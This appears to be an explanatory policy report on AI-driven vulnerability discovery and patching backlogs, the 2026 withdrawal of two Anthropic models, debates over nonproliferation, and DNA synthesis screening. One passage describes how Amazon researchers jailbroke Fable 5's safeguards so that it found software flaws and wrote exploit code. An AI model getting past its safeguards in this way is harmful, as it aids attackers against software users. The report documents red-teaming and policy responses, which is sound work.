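Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. The table compares the 2 November count with the May count given in eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*.

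| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

Triage is one bottleneck. By November the outside firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the possible flaws. Anthropic also sent 3,225 reports straight to maintainers without this review, sometimes at the maintainers' request, so some of those may be false alarms.

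The bigger gap is between reported and patched flaws. Maintainers had patched 6% of reported flaws by May and 12% by November. But reports arrived faster than patches, so the number of unpatched reported flaws roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers released just over three patches a day between the two dates. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even with no new reports. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

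The real position is probably somewhat better than this. Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement, some reports describe flaws that are not worth fixing, and many reports were recent. The comparison with May is also imperfect because Anthropic removed duplicates from its November totals, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). But these corrections would have to be very large to reduce four years to one.

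Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average can include only patched flaws, and by then maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported.

Maintainers have good reasons to be slow. A single report can take hours or days to evaluate, even if the flaw turns out to be harmless, according to CNCF's *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine reports a growing load at two projects that much of the internet depends on. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, now gets about 70 security reports and enquiries a month, up from about nine. Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, called its private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports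 more slowly.

Repair goes much faster when an organisation finds flaws in its own code. Business customers of Claude Security, which scans a company's software and suggests fixes, patched more than 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks, using a model that was already publicly available. Anthropic attributes the faster repair largely to the companies fixing their own code, without having to go through volunteers and a disclosure process.

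### Time to install and time to attack

Anthropic's count does not cover whether users install a patch, and the company warns that a patched flaw may still be present on many users' machines. The best figures on installation come from a yearly study of data breaches by the telecoms company Verizon. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* notes that 31% of breaches began with a software flaw, more than with any other means of entry. Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* reports that the median time to patch rose from 32 days to 43, while the median organisation faced about 50% more critical flaws than a year earlier. Hive Security (2026) reports that organisations had fully repaired only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of those that attackers were known to be using, down from 38%.

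These figures predate Glasswing, as they cover incidents between November 2024 and October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). So organisations were already getting slower at installing fixes before Mythos Preview added to the backlog.

Attackers got faster over the same years. Google measures the average time between the release of a patch and the first attack that uses the flaw. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, that time fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus 1 day in 2024, and Google estimates minus 7 days for 2025. A negative number means that attacks began, on average, before a patch existed. The security company Rapid7 measured the time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on the US government's list. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability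 Disclosure* reports that the median fell from 8.5 days to 5.

The negative average is an argument for Glasswing. If attackers know about a flaw before the maintainer does, users cannot protect themselves by updating quickly, because no update exists yet. A defender has to find the flaw first. But attackers can learn from a patch that a flaw existed and roughly where it was, so users who delay installing it may be in more danger than before its release. Producing many patches therefore helps organisations that install them quickly and can hurt those that don't.

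### The argument that defenders gain more

In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue from history that defenders can gain the advantage over attackers. Their closest precedent is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what makes it fail. Fuzzers have been "superhuman" at finding flaws for years. Anyone can download one, including attackers, but they became mainly a tool for defence. Defenders had deeper access to the systems they were testing, and the security industry paid for much of the development.

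The essay also describes the early internet worms, programs that spread on their own between computers and caused billions of dollars in damage. At the time, teenagers could bring down large shopping sites and search engines. Companies responded by building safer browsers and operating systems, testing their software automatically, getting better at patching, and paying outsiders who reported flaws (bug bounties). Governments did not respond by restricting access to computers.

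Kapoor and Narayanan admit that this was painful and that government help might have reduced the harm. They don't expect the transition to AI to be smooth either. The precedent supports the view that societies eventually adapt to better attack tools, but it is weaker evidence that they adapt in time, since much of the damage came first.

The comparison with fuzzers is also incomplete. A fuzzer shows that a program fails, but an attacker then needs considerable skill to exploit the failure. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview's clearest jump was in exploiting such failures. If models can do this cheaply, they remove one of the main obstacles for attackers that made free fuzzers tolerable. Defenders benefit from the same skill, because a working demonstration proves that a flaw is real and helps them decide what to fix first. But they still have to write the patch and get people to install it.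 Justin Cappos, a computer security professor at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI was not quite as good at fixing flaws as at exploiting them.

AI has also put bug bounties under strain. In January 2026 curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended its bounty after a flood of worthless AI-written reports. The share of reports that described real flaws then rose above its 2024 level, but in Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*, Stenberg warns that good reports can overload maintainers too. Bounties are useful when few people can find flaws, but when finding them is easy, the money would do more good paying people to check reports and write fixes.

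The curl example is somewhat encouraging, though. If a thoroughly tested program has few flaws left that a strong model can find, the current surge in discovered flaws may be a backlog that maintainers can clear, after which attackers would also find fewer. A better model might start another surge. OpenSSF's *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026), a guide from an open-source security foundation, takes the optimistic view that AI changes the speed of attacks, reports and fixes but not the basic principles of security.

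### Schools, hospitals and small utilities

The argument that AI favours defenders is much weaker for organisations that cannot install fixes quickly. A large software company can test an update on thousands of machines and release it the same week. A hospital may have to check that the update works with equipment it uses around the clock, and a small water company may have nobody whose main job is security. Kapoor and Narayanan say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk, and call Glasswing "important but insufficient".

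Anthropic responds that its partners' code is used very widely. When a cloud provider repairs its own servers, a school that rents space on them becomes safer without doing anything, and a browser that updates itself protects a clinic in the same way. This is probably Glasswing's largest benefit to small organisations, but it does not extend to software that they run and update themselves, or to programs that nobody maintains. Christopher Robinson, the chief technology officer of OpenSSF, estimates that between 16% and 40% of open-source projects have been retired or abandoned although people still use them.

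Access to the model was also very limited. About 200 organisations had joined the project by June, but Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

Small organisations can take some precautions that do not depend on a patch arriving in time. Anthropic recommends requiring a second proof of identity at login, choosing safer default settings and keeping detailed logs, all long-standing advice. Kapoor and Narayanan want experts to use AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals and small businesses, and want bug bounties to cover more than technology companies' products.

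### The AI Cyber Challenge

The US government had tried a version of the same idea before Mythos Preview existed. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health. Teams had to build systems that find and patch flaws in open-source software without human help.

*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition's design. Seven of 42 teams reached the final in August 2025, where their systems ran on their own for about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. The organisers planted flaws in real programs. They wrote most of the flaws themselves, modelling them on historical ones, so that a language model could not simply reproduce a memorised answer.

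The competition's scoring favoured repair. A working patch earned up to six points, and proof that a flaw existed earned at most two. Late submissions lost up to half their value, and teams lost points for inaccurate ones. In the semifinal, a team could submit a patch only for a flaw it had proved itself, which was unfair to systems good at repair but poor at discovery. The organisers dropped that rule for the final and tested every patch against all the teams' evidence.

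The finalists together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the rates were 37% and 25%. Patches took an average of 45 minutes, and each task cost about $152. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. CyberScoop reported that they patched 11 of the 12 in Java programs but none of the six in C programs.

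These results are strong evidence that AI can repair flaws as well as find them. The finalists patched about 80% of the planted flaws they found, whereas maintainers have patched 12% of those that Anthropic reported, but the two percentages describe different tasks. The organisers gave each system a prepared testing program as a starting point, and counted a patch once it removed the flaw without breaking the software in tests. In practice, a maintainer also has to trust a stranger's code enough to accept it, and users have to install it. These steps may soon be harder than writing the patch.

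The contest also gave broader access than Glasswing. DARPA had all seven teams publish their systems as open source, so a small software supplier can use them without an invitation. Attackers can use them too, a risk that people already accept with fuzzers. DARPA and ARPA-H set aside another $1.4 million to help the teams bring their tools into critical software, and Robinson hopes to offer the systems to open-source maintainers.

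### Other programmes for defenders

OpenAI runs similar schemes, Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak, and has a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. According to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), outside tests suggest that this model matches Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws. Early users of both companies' models said that people still had to direct them and check their work. In October Anthropic reorganised its own access into three tiers, and security professionals can apply for the one that fits their work.

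Other programmes try to ease the workload of the people who repair flaws. In March the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in open-source security grants from seven organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In July the US government launched Gold Eagle, which is meant to become a clearinghouse for flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat committed $5 billion and 20,000 engineers to Lightwell, which repairs open-source software for business customers.

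The most direct response to the backlog is Akrites, which the Linux Foundation (2026) launched in June with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others. It gives maintainers one team to work with instead of many uncoordinated reporters. Anyone who reports a flaw to Akrites must include a proposed patch. The team removes duplicates, which Robinson put at about 30% of the first few thousand reports, and tests each patch before passing it on. If a critical program has no active maintainer, Akrites will fill that role. JPMorgan Chase's head of security wants the project to count how many patches users install, which would be a better measure of success than the number published.

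Some of the programmes protect their members first, because telling everyone about a flaw at once would also tell attackers. Athena, a coalition led by the software company Chainguard, repairs flaws privately and gives members the repaired versions before the flaws become public. A bank in the coalition can then be safe for weeks while a hospital outside it runs the old version. IBM offers part of Lightwell free to more than 185 research universities and 100 large non-governmental organisations and think tanks, though these are not the schools and small utilities that Kapoor and Narayanan worry about.

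It is too early to say how well the newer programmes work. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, told *Infosecurity Magazine* that starting and promoting such a project is much easier than managing disclosure on a large scale.

### The outages of November 2026

Faster patching carries a risk, because an update can break the system it is supposed to protect. This became a public issue in November 2026, when several large organisations had failures within a week. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes them. Microsoft's email and workplace services failed on 11 November. Two days later, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours. Payments at JPMorgan Chase were delayed on 16 November, and on 17 November Apple,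 the hotel company Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) had problems.

US officials publicly attributed one of these outages, at the NSA, to security patching. AI had helped to find flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many of the world's websites, and in October the authorities issued an urgent alert about them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did not "come back up" as expected after the patching, and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency said only that an internal network for classified information had gone down during "scheduled routine maintenance". Both accounts can be true, since installing patches is a normal part of maintenance.

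The evidence about the banks is second-hand. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked their outages to badly installed patches, and a newspaper reported that bank chiefs had told Congress the same. JPMorgan Chase publicly blamed a software bug. Microsoft traced its failure partly to a defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer, and said that AI had not caused the failure. Microsoft did not say what the fix was for. Officials did not attribute the FAA's failure to patching, and the government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them.

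The outages as a group do not show that AI-driven patching is breaking critical systems, but the NSA case shows that the risk is real, even for an agency with plenty of technical expertise. In *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that former security officials also warn that pressure to fix flaws quickly can lead to more downtime if people are careless.

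Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a non-profit, told *Fortune* that staff do not always have time to test every update fully, because there are so many and attackers can use the known flaws. He thinks organisations have to go through this phase, and compares it to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is annoying but much better than a collapse. The comparison is fair for a website, but an outage at a hospital can itself do serious harm, because patients may depend on the system.

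An organisation can reduce the risk by trying each update on a few machines first and keeping the old version ready, but this takes staff and time. Bank of America disclosed in October that it had hired 1,000 contractors to work with 3,000 of its own employees on patching flaws that Mythos had exposed. A school district or a small water company has to choose between speed and caution with far fewer people.

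## The forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave defenders a powerful model before attackers had anything like it. In June 2026 the US government tried nonproliferation instead, ordering Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models. The company switched them off for everyone, including defenders.

The two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, share one underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it.

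| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on voluntary testing of frontier models before release |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic disables them worldwide |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies |
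| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 7 July | OpenAI announces that GPT-5.6 will go on general release two days later |

### A voluntary framework and a compulsory order

Much of the June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, was a resilience programme. Trump told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including frontier models where appropriate. Agencies also had to set up a clearinghouse to confirm software flaws and coordinate patches.

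The rest of the order concerned the models themselves. The director of the National Security Agency would use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Their developers could choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing. Agencies had 60 days to design the scheme, so it did not exist when the Commerce Department acted ten days after the order.

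The department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on a Friday. It covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users.

Officials gave two reasons, which are only loosely related. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dawn, describes a letter seen by Reuters in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company understood the concern to be a jailbreak of Fable 5.

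Researchers at Amazon had found the jailbreak. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws, and all eight models Anthropic tested could write the same code. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who had spoken to technical staff involved, also said that the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models.

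If so, the withdrawal could not keep the reported capability from a foreign intelligence service. It could at most guard against a worse jailbreak that would give users of Fable 5 the full abilities of Mythos 5. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos explains that only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks. Nobody had found a jailbreak that broad, but Anthropic itself thought somebody probably would eventually. This is the best public argument for the suspension, but it applied almost as well on 1 July, when the model came back.

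### What defenders lost and gained

Losing Fable 5 probably did defenders little immediate harm, because they had used it for only three days and could get the disputed help from other models. Losing Mythos 5 mattered more. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that more than 100 US companies and institutions that operate and defend critical infrastructure were to get it back after two weeks. Glasswing's foreign partners had to wait longer, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over their access. A power company in an allied country was therefore worse off than one in Ohio, though both might run the same software.

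Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse its decision, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Their larger worry was that AI companies would remove useful abilities from their models to avoid the same treatment. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, had read Amazon's findings and said any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. She was at least partly right, because Anthropic's new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

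The government gained more access. Anthropic promised to let officials test important new models and their safeguards before broad release, to tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, and to provide computing power for their research. The company had already worked with the government on testing, and a person close to it told Reuters that officials had approved Fable 5 before its release. The withdrawal was a disruptive way to get these commitments, though it may have sped them up.

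Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate each one by four criteria:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack;
- how easily other people can obtain it.

If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first criterion. If officials had agreed on such a scale beforehand, they would have known to ask what weaker models could do before withdrawing this one.

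OpenAI faced softer pressure. At the government's request, it first released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies whose participation officials had approved (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected that this process keeps the best tools from cyber defenders, among others, and should not become the long-term default. It released the model generally after further government testing. A White House official insisted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted". That is hard to reconcile with the approved list of customers, and OpenAI had just seen the government force its main rival to withdraw two models.

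### The argument against nonproliferation

Kapoor and Narayanan objected to such restrictions in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argued that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to the enriched uranium in a nuclear weapon, that its main techniques are well known, and that rivals, especially states, can match the best models within months.

Falling costs weaken any barrier over time. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that a single technical breakthrough could make powerful models much cheaper to train. A society that had relied on keeping them scarce would then face the danger suddenly and without other defences. "AI as Normal Technology" argues that a leak would have the same effect.

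"AI as Normal Technology" also expects restriction to concentrate the market, since large companies can bear the cost of a licence more easily than small ones. If thousands of products then depend on the same few models, one weakness affects all of them. The paper compares this to the worms of the 2000s, which spread so widely because so many computers ran Windows. The June withdrawal exposed a related weakness, as one letter to one company cut off users worldwide from a model within hours.

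Finally, Kapoor and Narayanan predict that if a government restricts closed models, people will use open-weight ones instead, and the government will want to restrict those too. It might then require approval for every release, or limit where AI researchers can work. They ask supporters of nonproliferation to say in advance where they would stop.

The events of summer 2026 offer some support for this prediction. The government went from a voluntary scheme to a compulsory order in ten days, and within another two weeks it had put pressure on a second company. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a blog post from the technology-policy think tank Foundation for American Innovation, treats these events as proof that the executive order had created de facto compulsory licensing. In August the administration reportedly finished its framework but kept it secret. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump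 Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls that framework voluntary "in name only".

But the government lifted the controls after 18 days, and GPT-5.6 spent only about two weeks in limited release. The August framework leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). So officials had not taken the step that Kapoor and Narayanan fear most, but they had left the gap that the two say makes nonproliferation ineffective. The framework relies on cooperation from American developers, so it does not cover a capable Chinese model that anyone can download.

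Withdrawing an American model may even encourage people to use Chinese ones. Five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) warned the administration in August that customers who could lose an American model without notice would turn to Chinese alternatives. They noted that the share price of one Chinese AI lab roughly doubled after the June withdrawal. This is weak evidence that customers switched, since a share price can rise for many reasons, but the risk of losing a model without notice does give them a reason to switch.

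Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is stronger against permanent restriction than against delay. They accept that restricting access might help in the short run, and a delay of a few months can be valuable if defenders use it to make repairs. The June withdrawal was not designed for this, because it also took the model away from defenders.

### Three criteria for extraordinary intervention

In the same essay, Kapoor and Narayanan give three criteria for judging how "extraordinary" a government intervention is. An intervention is more extraordinary if it restricts people because of expected harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal processes of government. The more criteria it meets, the stronger the justification it needs. They wrote this before the June withdrawal, so the withdrawal is a good case for testing the criteria.

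The withdrawal was precautionary. Lutnick wrote of a risk that foreign intelligence services would use the models, and Anthropic said that nobody had shown it a jailbreak that had led to harm. Kapoor and Narayanan consider precaution harder to justify when a less restrictive alternative exists. One existed here, since Anthropic could have trained the new classifier while keeping the model available or switching off only its riskier features. Four members of the U.S. House of Representatives asked Lutnick whether his department had given the company a chance to fix the problem first (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

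Still, this criterion would also count against a wise precaution. If a model is dangerous, a government that waits for proof of harm acts too late, and suspending a closed model is at least reversible. The decision should be judged by the quality of the evidence behind it, and the government disclosed very little of that evidence.

**Burden on others.** The order burdened people who had done nothing wrong, such as Anthropic's customers and foreign employees. It is less clear whether Anthropic was one of these blameless parties. It did not attack anyone, and Kapoor and Narayanan would not hold a toolmaker responsible for every misuse of its tools. But it had chosen to sell the model and was responsible for the safeguards that Amazon's researchers bypassed. People expect a car company to recall a car with bad brakes, even though the company does not intend crashes. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic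 disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes a harsher view from the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who thinks a company that describes its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

The Commerce Department's action had some democratic basis, since it relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Congress had passed. In Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer makes the government's case that export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology, and that a frontier model is exactly the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern.

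An expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Other experts doubted that it applied, because customers use the models remotely and the regulations do not control remote access. The House members understood that the department had used an "is informed" letter, with which it can tell a company that it needs a licence without setting a general rule. They asked whether the department had skipped the consultation between agencies and the public notice that the 2018 law requires before the government controls an emerging technology. The department then negotiated the models' return in private.

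The withdrawal therefore scores high on all three criteria, although the second is debatable for Anthropic itself. The public evidence is much weaker than the test requires. Secret evidence could change that judgement, but outsiders cannot assess it.

The limits on GPT-5.6 were milder in that they came before launch and disrupted no existing customers. But the process was worse, because the government made an informal request, which left no formal decision for OpenAI to appeal or for Congress to examine.

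### How well the encryption and nuclear precedents fit

In the 1990s the US government feared that encryption would let criminals hide their communications from the police. It restricted exports of encryption software, proposed compulsory "backdoors" for investigators, and opened a criminal investigation of Phil Zimmermann, who had written the encryption program PGP. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually undid most of these restrictions, and encryption later made online banking and shopping possible. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that this shows how a government can restrict a technology because of its dangers while underestimating its value to defenders.

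The precedent fits open-weight models well, because people can copy them as freely as they copied PGP. It fits Fable 5 less well, because Anthropic kept the model on servers under its control and could switch it off the same evening, while Zimmermann could not have recalled his program. Encryption also mainly protects information, whereas a model that can exploit software flaws is directly useful for attack.

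Kapoor and Narayanan give another example from the same decade that is closer to a compromise. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have criminalized distributing any bomb-making information online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. The equivalent for AI would be to punish people who use models for attacks, and Trump's June order tells the attorney general to prioritize such prosecutions. This preserves access for everyone else, but it deters only people the police can catch.

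Nuclear weapons are the main example of nonproliferation that has partly worked. Kapoor and Narayanan stress that it took an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. They think it was enforceable only because enriched uranium is so hard to obtain.

The advanced chips that companies need to train frontier models are a partial equivalent of uranium. They are physical, expensive and made by few companies, so governments can restrict them, and the US does. Kapoor and Narayanan regard these controls as a modest intervention on which reasonable people can differ. They do not think the controls can keep dangerous capabilities scarce for long, because a finished model needs far less computing to run than to train, and people can download one or rent access to it. By contrast, a country with a uranium mine cannot build a bomb just from knowing that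 another country has one.

US chip policy also made the June order look odd. Dean Ball, who served briefly in the Trump administration, pointed out that the administration was willing to export advanced chips to China while banning Britain from using America's best models.

### The case for extraordinary action

The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, praises "AI as Normal Technology" as one of the wisest things written about AI and thinks the economic evidence so far fits it. But he considers AI abnormal in its dangers, which can emerge without anyone having planned or predicted them. For example, training a model to write better code may also make it better at hacking. Thompson sees this as a reason for governments to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

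Thompson also takes seriously the possibility that AI will start to improve itself. He contrasts it with cars, which changed the world but did not "transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". He cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who put the chance of AI starting to improve itself by 2028 at 60%.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that Thompson leaves the extraordinary measures vague, so nobody can weigh their drawbacks. They would rely instead on downstream defences, many of which work regardless of where the threat comes from.

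This deals well with new ways of making known weapons, but less well with Thompson's main point. If nobody can predict what a model will be able to do, nobody can build a specific defence in advance. That uncertainty also makes it hard to write a sensible ban. It most directly supports examining new models before release. The two sides are closer on this than they seem, because Kapoor and Narayanan count voluntary testing as a fairly ordinary intervention that could, if done well, give defenders more time.

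In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, make a more specific case for restriction. They propose keeping the most dangerous capabilities from terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track advanced chips, companies would guard model weights against theft, and developers would build in safeguards against misuse. They expect rival states to cooperate because neither China nor the United States wants terrorists to have an engineered virus, just as the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

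This avoids one of the objections to nonproliferation. Keeping a capability from China for long may be hopeless, but a small group without chips or researchers is much easier to hold back. The simplest option for such a group is to wait until someone publishes a comparable model, so the plan needs some limit on open-weight releases, at least for capabilities that could kill very large numbers of people. Kapoor and Narayanan see such limits as the start of an escalation, while supporters think they are worth the drawbacks in a few extreme cases. The disagreement is hard to settle in general because it depends on how much a particular model would help such a group and how many lives are at stake.

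The June order is a poor example of what Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want, because it did not distinguish between terrorists, British hospitals and Anthropic engineers with foreign passports.

### Radical optionality

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose that governments avoid overregulating AI in the short term while building the capacity to regulate it competently if that becomes necessary. They reject the idea that every gain in safety has to slow innovation. Bullock (2026) presents this approach as an alternative to both industry self-regulation and the precautionary principle.

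Competence has to be built before an emergency. In announcing the essay *Radical Optionality*, the Institute for Law & AI says that the necessary institutions will take years to build, so society cannot wait until dangerous capabilities arrive to start. The argument assumes that transformative AI is possible. Someone who doubts this can still support much of the programme, since Kapoor and Narayanan also want more technical expertise in government. But a doubter would worry more about how officials might use any new power to stop a release.

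In February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the military use them for every lawful purpose, and some observers saw the June order as further punishment. The lack of a proper procedure did not protect Anthropic, because the government used an export law instead. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes this as the worst version of a licensing system, because it had no agreed threshold and took effect only after customers had the product.

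Anthropic supports a legal power to block unsafe releases if the process is transparent and grounded in technical facts. The five senators also want a law. In the meantime, they asked the administration how it would give companies notice, let them submit evidence, set deadlines and hear appeals. They also asked how it would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a capability that poses an unacceptable risk.

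## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

On 3 June 2026, life scientists, technologists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the signatories, along with leaders of American companies that make the DNA. AI companies were asking the government to regulate the DNA synthesis industry nine days before it restricted Anthropic's models.

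Synthetic DNA is DNA that a machine builds from a written sequence. Laboratories order it online from suppliers and receive it a few days later. They usually use it for ordinary research on medicines, crops or vaccines. Suppliers can now make pieces long enough to assemble into whole genes, and even into the complete genomes of bacteria and viruses. A careless supplier could therefore sell someone part of a dangerous pathogen's genome.

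### Why defend at the point of purchase

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI may lower some information barriers to a biological attack. But in their second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that an attacker also needs materials, specialised equipment and tacit know-how, the practical skill people mostly gain by doing the work. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) say in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for an untrained person.

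A government can require a check when someone buys materials, but it cannot easily control who acquires skill. A DNA supplier knows the exact sequence and who is paying for it, context that an AI model usually lacks. The check works the same way whether the customer learned from a chatbot, a textbook or a doctorate, so nobody has to determine how much AI contributed. Kapoor and Narayanan also want trusted experts to try making dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find gaps in the defences.

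Screening, however, covers only DNA made from scratch. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University warns that scientists have many other ways of altering DNA, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a news story in *Science*.

### How a supplier screens an order

A thorough supplier screens an order in four steps:

1. It checks who the customer is and whether they have a plausible reason to want the DNA.
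2. Software compares the order with "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.
3. If the software finds a match, a specialist examines the order and may ask the customer about the project.
4. The supplier fills the order, refuses it or reports it to the authorities.

The second step depends on what counts as a sequence of concern. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the 2024 US framework asked suppliers to look for legally regulated pathogens and to try to catch other sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity. A longer list catches more dangerous orders, but it also flags more harmless ones because related organisms share many genes. Each flag takes up a specialist's time. A match does not prove bad intent, since a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a virus.

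The largest institutional gap is that some suppliers do not screen orders. Screening costs money and can delay delivery, so a company that skips it can charge less and deliver faster than its rivals. If that company sells something dangerous, most of the harm falls on other people.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. It also wants DNA to stay cheap and easy for legitimate customers to buy.

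If 80% of suppliers screened orders and 90% of those did it well, 72% of suppliers would catch a dangerous order. A malicious customer's chance of being caught would be lower than 72%, because they would look for one of the other 28% instead of choosing a supplier at random. For this reason Monrad and colleagues also want "strategic ambiguity", meaning that outsiders should not know which suppliers might let an order through. This is sensible, but it makes it harder for the public to hold a bad supplier to account. It is also hard to reconcile with the new US policy, under which the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers.

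Benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, are another gap. No supplier reviews the sequences unless the machine requires authorization before making them.

### The test with AI-designed proteins

In October 2025 the journal *Science* published a study of the software used in the second step. The researchers, led by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, tested whether it would recognise harmful proteins that AI had redesigned. They started with 72 proteins of concern and used freely available design tools to generate more than 70,000 variants on a computer. Then they ran the corresponding DNA sequences through four screening programs.

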